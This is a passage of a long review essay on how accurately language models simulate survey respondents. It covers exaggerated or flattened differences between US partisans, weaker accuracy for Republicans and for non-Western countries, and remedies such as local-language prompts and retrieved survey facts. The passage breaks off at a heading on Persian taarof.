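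Flattening can also exaggerate the effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose the averages differ by half a point on a rating scale and the standard deviation within each group is one point, giving an effect size of 0.5. If a model gets both averages right but shrinks the standard deviation to a quarter of a point, the effect size becomes 2, four times as large. Ye and colleagues compared experimental conditions rather than religious or political groups, but the arithmetic is the same.

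### Whether larger models close the gap

Larger models generally do better on SimBench. The post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 scored −0.2 with 8 billion parameters, 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion. Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling in size adds about the same number of points. But Gemma 3 did not improve between 12 and 27 billion parameters.

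Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference to its score. It raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini by 1.2 points and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.3. Naming a group lowered Claude's score by 4.61 points with this reasoning, compared with 3.13 without it.

Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94). Today's models have far more knowledge than those of early 2025, so they may well score higher on SimBench, but nobody seems to have published their results. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates in the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues would score about 48 by SimBench's formula. This doesn't show progress, because the best models of early 2025 had already scored about 60 on SimBench's American opinion questions, and the two sets of questions and groups differ.

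Tests on other tasks suggest that some of the old problems remain. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on economic games, personality questionnaires and related tasks. General-purpose models tended to predict averages better than models trained specifically on behavioural data, but they understated how much people vary. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested how closely models imitate people who use AI for coding and writing. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users, but only two model families improved consistently with size.

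A higher average also doesn't mean that the gap between groups is closing. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, using World Values Survey data from 17 countries and territories. They first tested 85 small base models that had the same design and source of web text but used different amounts of computation in training. Error fell steadily as computation increased.

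They then measured how well general ability predicted accuracy across 35 open base models with up to 70 billion parameters. General ability explained 60% of the variation between models in how accurately they simulated Canadians, but only 8% for people in Myanmar and 6% for Pakistanis. It predicted accuracy better for places whose large cities appeared more often in a sample of training text (a rank correlation of 0.8). Ziems and colleagues conclude that simulations of underrepresented populations will improve more slowly.

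Their results for Myanmar are less discouraging than this suggests. In the controlled test, more computation did reduce the error, and they estimate that 83 times as much could bring it close to zero. But the estimate extends a straight line far beyond the data. If the error instead followed a power law, the form they give for scaling in general, it would keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

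Ziems and colleagues defined their groups by seven attributes, including religiosity, but reported their results by country. The same data could show whether simulations of devout people improve as fast as those of secular people.

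## Supporters of US political parties

When a SimBench prompt named a political affiliation or ideology, the models' accuracy fell by about five points. The models may have either exaggerated or understated the differences between political groups. Several studies from 2026 seem to disagree about which error is more common. Some find simulated partisans far more divided than real ones, while others find that simulated people give similar answers whatever identity the prompt assigns.

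### How much of an answer politics explains

The most striking evidence of exaggeration comes from *When Synthetic Users Fail*, published in July 2026. Its main measure is the share of the variation in people's answers that a grouping explains, which statisticians write as η² ("eta squared"):

η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation

The total variation is the sum of the squared differences between each person's answer and the overall average. The variation between groups is the same sum, but with each person's answer replaced by their group's average.

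Suppose four liberals rate a statement 2, 3, 3 and 4, and four conservatives rate it 1, 2, 2 and 3. The group averages are 3 and 2, and the overall average is 2.5. The total variation, which is the sum of squared differences from the overall average, is 6. The variation between the groups is 8 × 0.5², or 2. Politics therefore explains a third of the variation, and the rest is disagreement within each group.

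Suppose a model gets both averages right but has every liberal answer 3 and every conservative answer 2. The total variation falls to 2, and politics explains all of it. Flattening alone can therefore produce a high η², even when the distance between the groups is correct.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B against answers from 2016 to 2024 in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Each prompt described a real respondent by age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The study then grouped people by political views, in seven categories from liberal to conservative, not by party.

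The gap was more extreme for confidence in banks than for gender roles. Political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation in confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the simulated variation. For gender roles, the figures were about 10% and 60 to 69%. Among real respondents, the share with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across the seven categories. Someone who relied on the simulation would conclude that trust in banks splits Americans along political lines.

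These two figures are far from typical. Across all the American groupings, which include sex and race, the median excess was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. The measure works only on questions with ordered answers, so it covers just three of the ten American questions: those on gender roles, banks and happiness.

Sample size may account for part of the typical excess. The real figures come from thousands of people, but the simulated ones from about 100 respondents per question. With seven groups and 100 single answers, chance produces an average η² of about 6% even if politics makes no difference, but it can't produce 67%.

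The study also used Cramér's V to cover all ten questions, which include abortion, gun permits and the death penalty. Cramér's V measures the association between two sets of categories on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6's median value was 0.152 above the real one. The excess was statistically clear in 22 of 40 combinations of question and grouping.

### Best guesses and real differences

One of the study's two prompts asked the model to predict how a specific person would answer. This can exaggerate the difference between groups even if the model's estimates for each group are perfectly accurate. Suppose 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives support a policy. The best guess is then that any given liberal supports it and any given conservative opposes it. If the model guesses this way for everyone, the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 100, and η² rises from 4% to 100%.

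The other prompt asked for the probability of each answer, which lets a model express disagreement within a group. If the excess came only from models giving their best guess, it should shrink with this prompt. The median excess fell from 5.1 to 3.1 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B but rose from 8.1 to 10.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At least some of Claude's exaggeration must therefore come from its estimates about the groups.

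The more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 with both prompts. No model predicted individual Americans' answers better than a simple table, built from other respondents, of the most common answer among people with the same education, race, sex and political views. The table was right 58.9% of the time. A campaign with access to the survey would therefore predict answers at least as well with such a table as with any of the models.

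In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, a draft from January 2026, Shor, Kennedy and Austin compared simulated respondents with real ones from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, on 30 policy questions. They used each person's answers to estimate a single position on a left-right scale. Of the 27 models, 26 overstated the distance between Democrats and Republicans, including GPT-5 mini by 94% and Claude 3 Haiku by 256%. These models also answered for one respondent at a time, so part of the excess may again come from the models giving their best guess for each person.

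### Evidence that simulated groups hardly differ

The August 2026 study *Readable, Faithful, Used* provides contrary evidence. It used Mistral 7B, an open base model from 2023, to simulate 169 groups defined by two attributes each, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. Replacing the whole identity changed the model's answers by less than 2% of their error. In one example, two age groups differed by 11 percentage points in reality but by only 1.7 points in the simulation. For a post-trained version of Mistral 7B, the average change was still only 3.9% of the error.

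The calculation measures only movement toward the second group's real answers, so it would not detect an equally large shift in a wrong direction. It also relies on the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. The model might distinguish the groups more clearly in free text, which the study did not test.

The study also measured how far apart the groups were in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and compared these distances with the differences between the groups' survey answers. For groups defined by age and party, the correlation was about 0.6 in the part of the model where it was strongest, but it was only 0.2 to 0.3 for groups defined by race and religion. This suggests that Mistral 7B had learned something about which political groups resemble each other, but that this had little effect on its answers.

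This internal map was weakest for race, but the answers about race were not consistently the weakest. Swapping identities had the smallest effect for groups defined by religion and party, and almost nine times as large an effect for groups defined by race and ideology.

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (June 2026). They took pairs of groups that disagree strongly in real life, defined by up to four attributes such as age, income and political orientation, and checked whether the pairs with the largest real differences also had the largest simulated ones. The tasks were American opinion questions, moral dilemmas about self-driving cars and ratings of how appealing websites look.

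The best correlation was 0.30, from the base version of Qwen3 8B on the opinion questions. GPT-4o's correlation on the websites was −0.37, so groups with larger real differences tended to have smaller simulated ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues interpret the weak correlations as flattening across populations.

### Why the studies disagree

The four studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

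| Study | Models | Identity in the prompt | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Synthetic Users Fail* | Four post-trained models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Seven attributes | Share of variation explained | Too high, by up to about 65 points |
| Shor and colleagues | 27 models, including GPT-5 mini | Demographics and politics | Distance between parties | Too large in 26 models |
| *Readable, Faithful, Used* | Mistral 7B, base and post-trained | Two attributes | Movement of answers after an identity swap | Less than 4% of the error |
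| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Several open models and GPT-4o | Up to four attributes | Correlation of real and simulated gaps | 0.30 at best |

Much of the conflict with the June study comes from the choice of measure. A correlation measures whether the gaps fall in the right places, but not their overall size. A model that doubled every real gap would score a perfect 1. A model that invented a large divide over banks and missed a real one elsewhere would score badly, even though it exaggerated the divide over banks. Selecting only pairs that disagree strongly also tends to weaken a correlation, because the real gaps then vary less. The June result is good evidence that models misplace differences between groups, but it doesn't show that models shrink those differences.

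The August result is harder to reconcile because it does concern size. The model's training is one likely reason, since only the post-trained models exaggerated group differences in the comparison by Grief-Albert and colleagues. But post-training can't fully explain the result, because the post-trained Mistral 7B barely reacted to identity either, while Llama 3.1 8B, a later model of similar size, exaggerated group differences. The model's age and the use of letter probabilities may both matter, but no study has varied them separately.

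Prompts also differ in how much non-political detail they include. Xiao and colleagues tested personas with 26 attributes and found that political ideology hardly affected moral judgements. Bhattacharyya and colleagues likewise found that richer descriptions brought a model's internal representations of different personas closer together, by up to 59%. They also found that political identity was among the attributes that most often reduced accuracy when combined with others. Yet the July study found strong exaggeration when prompts included seven attributes, so extra detail does not reliably reduce the effect of politics.

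Even the order of the details can matter. Shor and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer for 200 respondents, shuffling the same facts about them 100 times. Simulated support for one abortion policy ranged from 21% to 41% depending on the order. Newer models may be steadier, but in the July study, reversing the order of the answer options still changed about 10% of the Claude models' single answers.

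The topic probably matters too. A political label has little obvious bearing on how someone rates websites, whereas gender roles are a familiar political dispute. Confidence in banks fits this explanation less well, because the real divide between the parties' supporters is tiny. The models may have applied a general idea of how conservatives feel about business to a question where it hardly holds.

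When someone asks a recent chat model how Democrats and Republicans differ on a policy, the more likely error is exaggeration. The two studies that found exaggeration used newer models, on average, and questions closer to that request. The August result is a reason for caution about small models and about answers taken from the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters.

### Whether models simulate conservatives or liberals worse

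When a model misjudges the distance between two groups, it may be wrong about either group or both. Much of the early evidence suggested that models misrepresented conservatives. This evidence drew on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. In surveys, liberals tend to stress harm and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to the other three.

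In *Political Bias in LLMs* (2025, first released in 2024), Münker had 12 open models fill in the theory's questionnaire as liberals, moderates and conservatives, 50 times for each. On a scale from 0 to 5, the simulated liberals differed from real liberals by an average of 0.665, and the simulated conservatives differed from real conservatives by 0.972. Münker suggests that progressive views may be more common in the training text, or that post-training may favour them.

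Those averages combine three sets of human answers, one of them from South Korea. The gap is narrower in the sample of 7,226 Americans alone, with average distances of about 0.78 from liberals and 0.95 from conservatives. In this sample, three of the 12 models are closer to conservatives than to liberals. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, is 0.37 away from conservatives and 0.95 away from liberals.

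In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) gave agreement statements from the same line of research to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and Wizard Vicuna. The models' simulated conservatives differed significantly from real ones on all five moral foundations, by 0.44 to 0.80 points on a six-point scale. Their simulated liberals differed significantly on three, by no more than 0.29 points, and matched real liberals on fairness and purity.

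The simulated conservatives may have been inaccurate because the models mostly kept the answers they gave without a persona. Telling the models to answer as a conservative made no significant difference on four of the five foundations, while telling them to answer as a liberal lowered their scores for purity and authority by more than 1.5 points. A simple liberal lean doesn't seem to be the cause, since the answers without a persona matched neither group and showed stronger agreement than people's answers did with statements of every kind.

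Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also tried short biographies, such as that of a 61-year-old hardware store owner in Iowa. For conservatives, these increased the error on authority from 0.44 to 1.38 points and also increased the errors on purity and loyalty, but they reduced the errors on fairness and harm.

Both moral-foundations studies compare models with volunteers whom the same group of psychologists surveyed more than a decade earlier, so the two do not count as independent confirmation. The beliefs of American conservatives and liberals may also have changed since then. Agreement with abstract statements about loyalty also differs from the policy views an advisor usually has to predict.

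In a 2026 test, Shor and colleagues asked 30 policy questions and compared the share of each party's real supporters who favoured each policy with the simulated share. The median error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats in all 31 models they list. It was 19 percentage points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats with GPT-5 mini, 33 and 20 with Gemini 3 Flash, and 30 and 12 with Grok 4.1 Fast.

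Errors in simulating each party's supporters can cancel out in the national total. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median error was 29 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, but only 9 for the public as a whole. A developer who checked only the national figures would miss the large error for Republicans.

But the same draft contains the best evidence against a general disadvantage for conservatives. When Shor and colleagues compared people's positions on the left-right line, the error was larger for Democrats in 18 of 27 models. Claude 3 Haiku's average squared error was 1.40 for Democrats and 0.70 for Republicans, and the 22-billion-parameter version of Mistral Small had errors of 1.14 and 0.37. Some models had larger errors for Republicans, including Grok 4.1 Fast, with 0.72 for Democrats and 1.46 for Republicans.

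Both results can be true because the second measure lets mistakes offset each other. Suppose a simulated Republican wrongly opposes background checks for gun buyers and wrongly supports a tariff on carbon. The first mistake moves the simulated person to the right and the second to the left, so they can end up near the correct place on the left-right line despite both errors. The line is better for judging how left-wing or right-wing a group is overall, while the separate questions are more useful for predicting whether it would accept a particular proposal.

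Asking models for a single best guess could also explain part of the Republican disadvantage. If a model always picks a party's majority answer, its error rate equals the share of supporters who gave a different answer. The model will then make more errors for the party that is more divided on the chosen questions, even if it understands both parties equally well. Asking models to estimate the percentage of supporters who chose each answer would test this explanation.

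Current evidence suggests that models predict Republicans' views on specific policies less accurately than Democrats'. Results on broader ideology are mixed, so users can't assume that models will simulate the same party less accurately on every question.

### How well partisans know each other

An inaccurate model could still be useful if people are even less accurate about their political opponents. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* summarises surveys in which people often misjudge the other party. Democrats underestimate how many Republicans think that sexism exists or that immigration can be good. Republicans overestimate how many Democrats want open borders or socialism. Each side also overestimates how much the other hates it.

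The summary gives two reasons for caution about these surveys. Some participants may answer to express dislike rather than to give a sincere estimate. Researchers may also choose questions that are likely to reveal large misperceptions. Someone who wanted to show that partisans understand each other could probably find questions on which they do.

The ideological Turing test, proposed by the economist Bryan Caplan, doesn't require researchers to choose questions. People write as if they belonged to the other side, and judges try to identify who is pretending. Experimental History describes an experiment for which 902 Democrats and Republicans each wrote a statement in 2019 of at least 100 words, beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". About half had to argue for the party they opposed, and they could earn a bonus by convincing most readers. Another 746 partisans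 then judged 16 statements each and could earn a bonus for correct answers.

The judges did no better than chance at telling genuine statements from imitations, even when the statements were supposedly from their own party. They called too many statements genuine, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Strong partisans were as good as moderates at imitating the other side.

A short statement is an easy test, however, because much of what a Republican would write in 100 words is common knowledge and the judges couldn't ask questions. A statistical model that learned from the wording identified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the imitations differed from the real statements in ways the judges missed.

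*Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility* (Petrova, 2026) describes a British version of the test, published in *Cognitive Science*. Charlotte Brand, Daniel Brady and Tom Stafford of the University of Sheffield had 600 people give reasons for and against their own position on COVID-19 vaccines, Brexit or veganism. Another 1,200 people rated how far they agreed with each argument, without knowing who had written it. An argument against the writer's own position passed if people on the other side agreed with it at least as much as with the average argument from their own side.

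By this standard, 54% of the imitations passed on vaccines, 64% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. Neither side of any dispute was better at imitating the other. People who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant or immoral, but frequent discussion with opponents did not predict success. The researchers had rewritten sarcastic or insulting arguments to sound sincere, which may have helped some imitations pass.

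These tests and the surveys require different knowledge, so their results don't contradict each other. A Democrat may know exactly how a Republican would argue against abortion and still overestimate how many Republicans want to ban it. A model can likewise write a statement that any Republican would accept as coming from a Republican, and then attribute that view to 95% of the party when the real share is 60%.

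### Where people and models did the same task

Few of these results allow a fair comparison of how accurate people and models are. The misperception surveys measure what people believe about the other party, while η² describes a whole simulated population.

The judging in the American experiment is one matching task. In May 2024, the researchers gave GPT-4 48 of the statements and the same instructions as the human judges. It accepted too many as genuine, even more readily than people did. However, this only tests whether a model can recognise an impostor, and it provides little evidence about current systems because it used just 48 statements and a model from 2023.

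The inkblot experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to simulation, because people and GPT-4o mini both guessed what Democrats and Republicans would see in the same images. Both exaggerated the difference between the parties, the model more than the people. Because the task has little to do with politics, it is a clean test of stereotyping, but it is a poor guide to how people or the model would predict views on taxes or abortion.

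A better comparison would ask partisans and a current model to estimate the same percentages for the same party, then check both against one survey. For written arguments, the model could write "I'm a Republican because" statements, and Republicans could judge them alongside imitations written by people. This approach would also suit an audit of an AI advisor.

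## National values in 59 countries

Both American parties are well represented in English text, but most Iraqis and Jordanians write in Arabic, so much of the English text about them probably comes from foreigners. If accuracy depends on how much a population has written about itself, comparing countries should show this more clearly than comparing parties.

In August 2026, Jian and colleagues published a comparison of 59 countries. They tested nine open models from 2023 and 2024, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Five came from Chinese developers (three Qwen2.5 models, ChatGLM3 and GLM-4), and the others were Llama and Mistral models.

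### How the scoring worked

The real answers came from the 2017–2022 World Values Survey, which asked people about family, religion, politics and trust. Jian and colleagues used the 160 questions common to all 59 countries. They divided each country's respondents into subgroups by two attributes chosen from gender, age, education and income, such as Ethiopian women aged 18 to 24. After they dropped subgroups with ten or fewer respondents and those without counterparts in other countries, 2,420 subgroups remained.

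Each prompt described a member of one subgroup and asked for the letter of one answer. The researchers treated the probabilities that the model gave to the letters as the subgroup's simulated response distribution. To compare this with the real distribution, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages the two distributions, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) ÷ 2, and measures how far each one lies from that average:

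JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ)

Accuracy is one minus this divergence, so a perfect match scores 1 and two distributions with no answer in common score 0. Moderate errors lower the score only slightly. If 80% of the farmers in the water dispute would accept the offer and the model predicts 60%, its accuracy is about 0.97.

A country's accuracy is the average over its questions and subgroups, with equal weight for each of 11 topics. The equality index then expresses how much the countries differ:

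equality index = standard deviation of the country accuracies ÷ their mean

A lower index means more equal accuracy, despite the index's name. GLM-4 9B had a mean accuracy of 0.739 and a standard deviation of about 0.036, which gives an index of 0.0486.

### Which countries the models simulated best

The models were most accurate for Australia, North America and Europe, and less accurate for Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. GLM-4 9B had the highest average accuracy, but six of the other eight models were more even across countries. ChatGLM3 6B was the most even, with an index of 0.0286 and an average accuracy of 0.675. The largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, was the least even, with an index of 0.0546 and an average accuracy of 0.602.

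A model whose accuracy varies more between countries can still do better for the countries it simulates worst. The published gaps between the best and worst countries imply that GLM-4 9B scored about 0.66 for the country it simulated worst, while ChatGLM3 scored about 0.62. GLM-4's accuracy varied more because it did so much better for the countries it simulated best.

For most models, accuracy rose with a country's income per person, internet use and quality of government. It also tended to be higher in individualistic cultures and lower in cultures that accept large differences in power. These characteristics usually occur together, so the correlations can't show which of them, if any, affects accuracy. A shortage of training text from poorer countries is a plausible cause, but Jian and colleagues did not measure how much of the training text came from each country.

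Models may also be less accurate for some countries because those countries' answers are more unusual. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday situations. All four models made smaller errors for more developed societies, with correlations between development and error from −0.52 to −0.77. But those societies also had more typical ratings, and their ratings varied more between situations. After the researchers adjusted for both properties, most or all of the link between development and error disappeared.

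The inequality is still harmful, because people in countries with unusual answers get worse simulations. But if unusual answers are the main problem, adding more text from poor countries might help less than the correlation with income suggests.

Jian and colleagues repeated the test with a second survey, the International Social Survey Programme, in 20 countries. Accuracy again differed between countries, and the most accurate model was again not the one whose accuracy varied least between them. More than half of the 20 countries were European, so this is a weaker test of the global pattern.

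### Convergence toward the United States

When surveyed on how much they trust their family, more than 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans answered "Trust completely". In GLM-4 9B's simulations, the figure was around 40% for both countries. On more than half of the survey's questions, the model's simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than like real Iraqis.

Jian and colleagues interpret this as convergence. They suggest that a model defaults to the answers of a country well represented in its training data, even when the prompt names a different country.

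Vague guessing by the model would explain the result on the family question equally well. The model's 40% is below both the American and Iraqi figures, so it was wrong about both countries and hardly distinguished them. A guess that spreads probability over several answers will usually come closer to the more divided population, which on family trust is the Americans. The analysis also covers only one model and one pair of countries.

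The evidence of an American default is better for newer models. When Eriksson and colleagues asked four models for ratings without naming a society, three gave answers closest to their own ratings for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was second closest. But real Americans ranked only between 4th and 24th among the 90 societies in how closely their answers matched these unprompted ratings. The default seems to be a model's own picture of the United States, which can be wrong.

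*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the answers of five earlier models favoured the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

Models can also compress the differences between countries, making them too similar without moving them all toward one country. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) had four models predict life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 for 64,000 people in 64 countries. After adjustment for factors such as income and health, real countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, while most simulated countries were within half a point of it. Iraq, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe were among the least satisfied countries in reality but only slightly below average in the simulations. Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied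 than the United States in reality, but the simulations did not show this advantage.

Naming a country moves a model's answers in roughly the right direction, but often not far enough. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier study of GPT models found that naming the country improved the match for 71 to 81% of countries.

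### Prompts in the local language

Jian and colleagues tested four remedies, starting with prompts in the country's language. Their most striking example is a question that makes people choose between freedom and security. In the survey, 90% of Jordanians chose security, while 70% of Americans chose freedom. With an English prompt, Qwen2.5 72B assigned 100% of Jordan's answers to freedom, even though the prompt named the country. With an Arabic prompt, it assigned 79.2% to security. By the formula above, its accuracy on this question rose from about 0.24 to 0.98.

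The 100% may partly reflect the method, because the model had to pick one letter. It might have given a less extreme figure if it had been asked for a percentage.

Jian and colleagues also tested the models in local languages for 27 countries where Chinese, Arabic, Spanish or English is a main language. Accuracy usually improved, but the Llama 3 models became less accurate for Arabic-speaking countries, and Qwen2.5 3B for Spanish-speaking ones. The gains were spread fairly evenly for four of the eight models. For the other four, they were concentrated in particular language groups, so the inequality moved to other countries.

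Suppose, for example, that a model's accuracy is 0.70 for an English-speaking country and 0.60 for both an Arabic-speaking and a Spanish-speaking one. Prompting in the local language raises accuracy to 0.80 for the Arabic-speaking country but doesn't change it for the Spanish-speaking one. Average accuracy rises from 0.63 to 0.70, but the equality index also rises, from 0.074 to 0.117, which means accuracy is less equal. The Arabic-speaking country is now the best simulated, and the Spanish-speaking country's gap from the leader has grown from 0.10 to 0.20.

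In newer models, the prompt's language has had less effect than the Jordan example might suggest. Wedgwood and colleagues found that changing the language without naming a country moved the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B slightly further from real people's answers, and improved only those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Eriksson and colleagues named the society, prompts in the local language reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a five-point range.

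Language alone cannot identify a country. In the survey of everyday norms, Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the difference between their answers in either English or Arabic.

### Survey facts, further training and preference training

Adding retrieved survey facts to the prompt worked more consistently. For each question, Jian and colleagues included the subgroup's real answers to three other questions. For example, the prompt for a question about family might include how likely young Ethiopians are to consider religion very important. When a simple word-matching search selected the three questions, GLM-4 9B's index fell from 0.0486 to 0.0255, and its average accuracy rose from 0.739 to 0.768. The accuracy gap between its best and worst countries narrowed from 0.140 to 0.082.

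In one version, the model first expanded on the question in its own words, and the search for facts used this longer text. With Qwen2.5 7B, this raised average accuracy from 0.539 to 0.573 but worsened the index from 0.0446 to 0.0716. Jian and colleagues suggest that the model's assumptions guided the search toward supporting facts.

This remedy requires a recent survey of the population being simulated. It helps a model use existing evidence about Iraqis, but it can't help with a population that nobody has surveyed.

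The third remedy was further training on text in the local language. Jian and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 7B with extra training in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish, and tested them on 12 countries. Average accuracy improved for every language. But the Arabic version's accuracy rose by about 3.4% for Morocco and 0.9% for Egypt, and fell by about 1.2% for Jordan. Arabic text comes from many countries, so more of it may teach a model little about any particular one.

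A model built for a language can also lack general ability. Wedgwood and colleagues had models predict how people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco would answer, and compared the predictions with each model's own answers in English with no country named. GPT-5.4's predictions were closer to the real answers by 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictions of Jais-2-8B, a much smaller model made for Arabic, were further away by 0.022.

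Preference training, which rewards replies that raters like, gave no consistent benefit. Jian and colleagues tried two training methods, each with preferences from people and from a GPT model. All four resulting versions of Qwen2.5 7B were less accurate than the original, and three were also less evenly accurate across countries. Human preferences usually preserved accuracy better than the GPT model's. Both sets of preferences concerned how helpful and harmless a reply was, so there was little reason to expect them to teach a model what people in different countries think. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that training directly on survey answers can erase differences between countries.

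### Whether frontier models show the same pattern

Nobody seems to have repeated the 59-country comparison on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence is *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), in which Bang, Kim and colleagues asked 16 models to estimate the percentages in seven survey programmes. They express a model's accuracy as a number of respondents, meaning the size of the random sample that would have the same average squared error. On a question that splits a country 60 to 40, a random sample of 17 people is typically off by about 12 percentage points, compared with 7 for a sample of 45.

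| Source of the estimate | European Social Survey | Afrobarometer | Latinobarómetro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every answer | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, a small open model | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 16 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45 | 17 | 17 |

The frontier models are much better than the small model on all three surveys, but the improvement is largest in Europe. In Europe, Claude Fable 5.2 is worth five times as many respondents as OLMo-3-7B, compared with a little over three times as many in Africa and Latin America.

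The top row shows that some of Europe's advantage comes from the questions. A uniform guess is worth twice as many respondents on the European survey as on the African one. Compared with that guess, Claude Fable 5.2 reduces the squared error by a factor of about six in Europe, five in Africa and three in Latin America, so by this standard Latin America is at a greater disadvantage than Africa.

Memorisation could also favour some countries. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the American General Social Survey, which suggests that it had learned some of the published results. Bang and colleagues therefore added 250 questions from polls taken after the models were trained. These polls covered the United States, Canada, Australia and six European countries, so they can't show how well the models would predict new surveys in Iraq or Jordan.

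Retrieval still helps newer models. When Bang and colleagues put real answers from the same survey in the prompt, the number of respondents needed to match the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol rose by about a fifth on 815 of the older questions. Same-survey answers helped more in American polls, but recent results from other pollsters hardly helped there.

Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking for a prediction about a named country improved the answers most for Jordan in three of their four models. Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also gained a lot, while Britain, Canada and the United States gained least. These gains are measured against the answers a model gives when nobody names a country. Those answers were already closer to British or American opinion, which left less to correct. The result shows that the models have some information about how Jordan differs, but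 they may still be less accurate there, in line with the usual pattern.

The models improved most on religion and did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. An AI advisor might therefore be right that Jordanians are more religious than Canadians and still misjudge whether they would trust a court or an election commission.

Multiple-choice surveys may understate the advantage of English-speaking countries. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared five of them with 70 others, using Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. When the models wrote freely without background information, their answers fitted the five countries better by 22 to 26 percentage points. With multiple choice, the gap was −1 to 11 points. Giving the models the country's name and information about its values reduced the free-text gap to 6–7 points. People usually ask AI advisors for free-text answers, so they should at least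 name the country they mean.

### Whether survey answers are sound ground truth

All these comparisons measure accuracy against survey answers, which depend on how people use the response scale as well as on their views. Suppose people in two countries hold the same views, but people in the first tend to choose "strongly agree" where people in the second choose a middle option. A model that tends to choose middle options will look more accurate for the second country, even though it represents both countries' views equally well.

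Within Europe, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found that models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, and that this gap was larger than the gap for any single demographic attribute. Differences in how strongly people answer could account for part of it, because Claude Opus 4.7 and a large Mistral model tended to choose the midpoint of the scale.

Translation can also change what a question means. The World Values Survey answers date from 2017 to 2022, and opinions in countries such as Ukraine or Myanmar may have changed since then. If they have, a model with more recent knowledge would score lower for giving answers that match current opinion.

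Unrepresentative samples are another concern, but they don't seem to explain the results on everyday norms. On average, 70% of each society's respondents in that survey were students. When Eriksson and colleagues told GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings and compared the estimates with real students' answers, the average correlation across societies was 0.30, close to the 0.28 for the general prompt and the full sample.

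Fear of speaking openly is harder to rule out. Chinese respondents reported much more trust in institutions than the world average, and Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did not reproduce this. The model may have misjudged what people in China think. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise the authorities to an interviewer, in which case the model could be closer than the survey to their private views.

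The same problem could contribute to the correlation between accuracy and good government, since people in freer countries have less reason to hide their opinions. Surveys that conceal each person's answer from the interviewer could test this. If models matched those answers better than they match answers to ordinary surveys, part of the apparent inequality in accuracy would come from the ordinary surveys.

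## Persian ritual politeness and advice about other cultures

Surveys of national values record what people say they believe. A user who deals with people from another country also needs to know what they mean when they make an offer or turn one down. In taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, people often don't mean their offers and refusals literally, which makes them hard for outsiders to interpret. A guest declines tea before accepting it, and a shopkeeper tells a customer there is no need to pay. Appropriate behavior depends on the setting, the people's ranks and what has just been said.

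### How the taarof test worked

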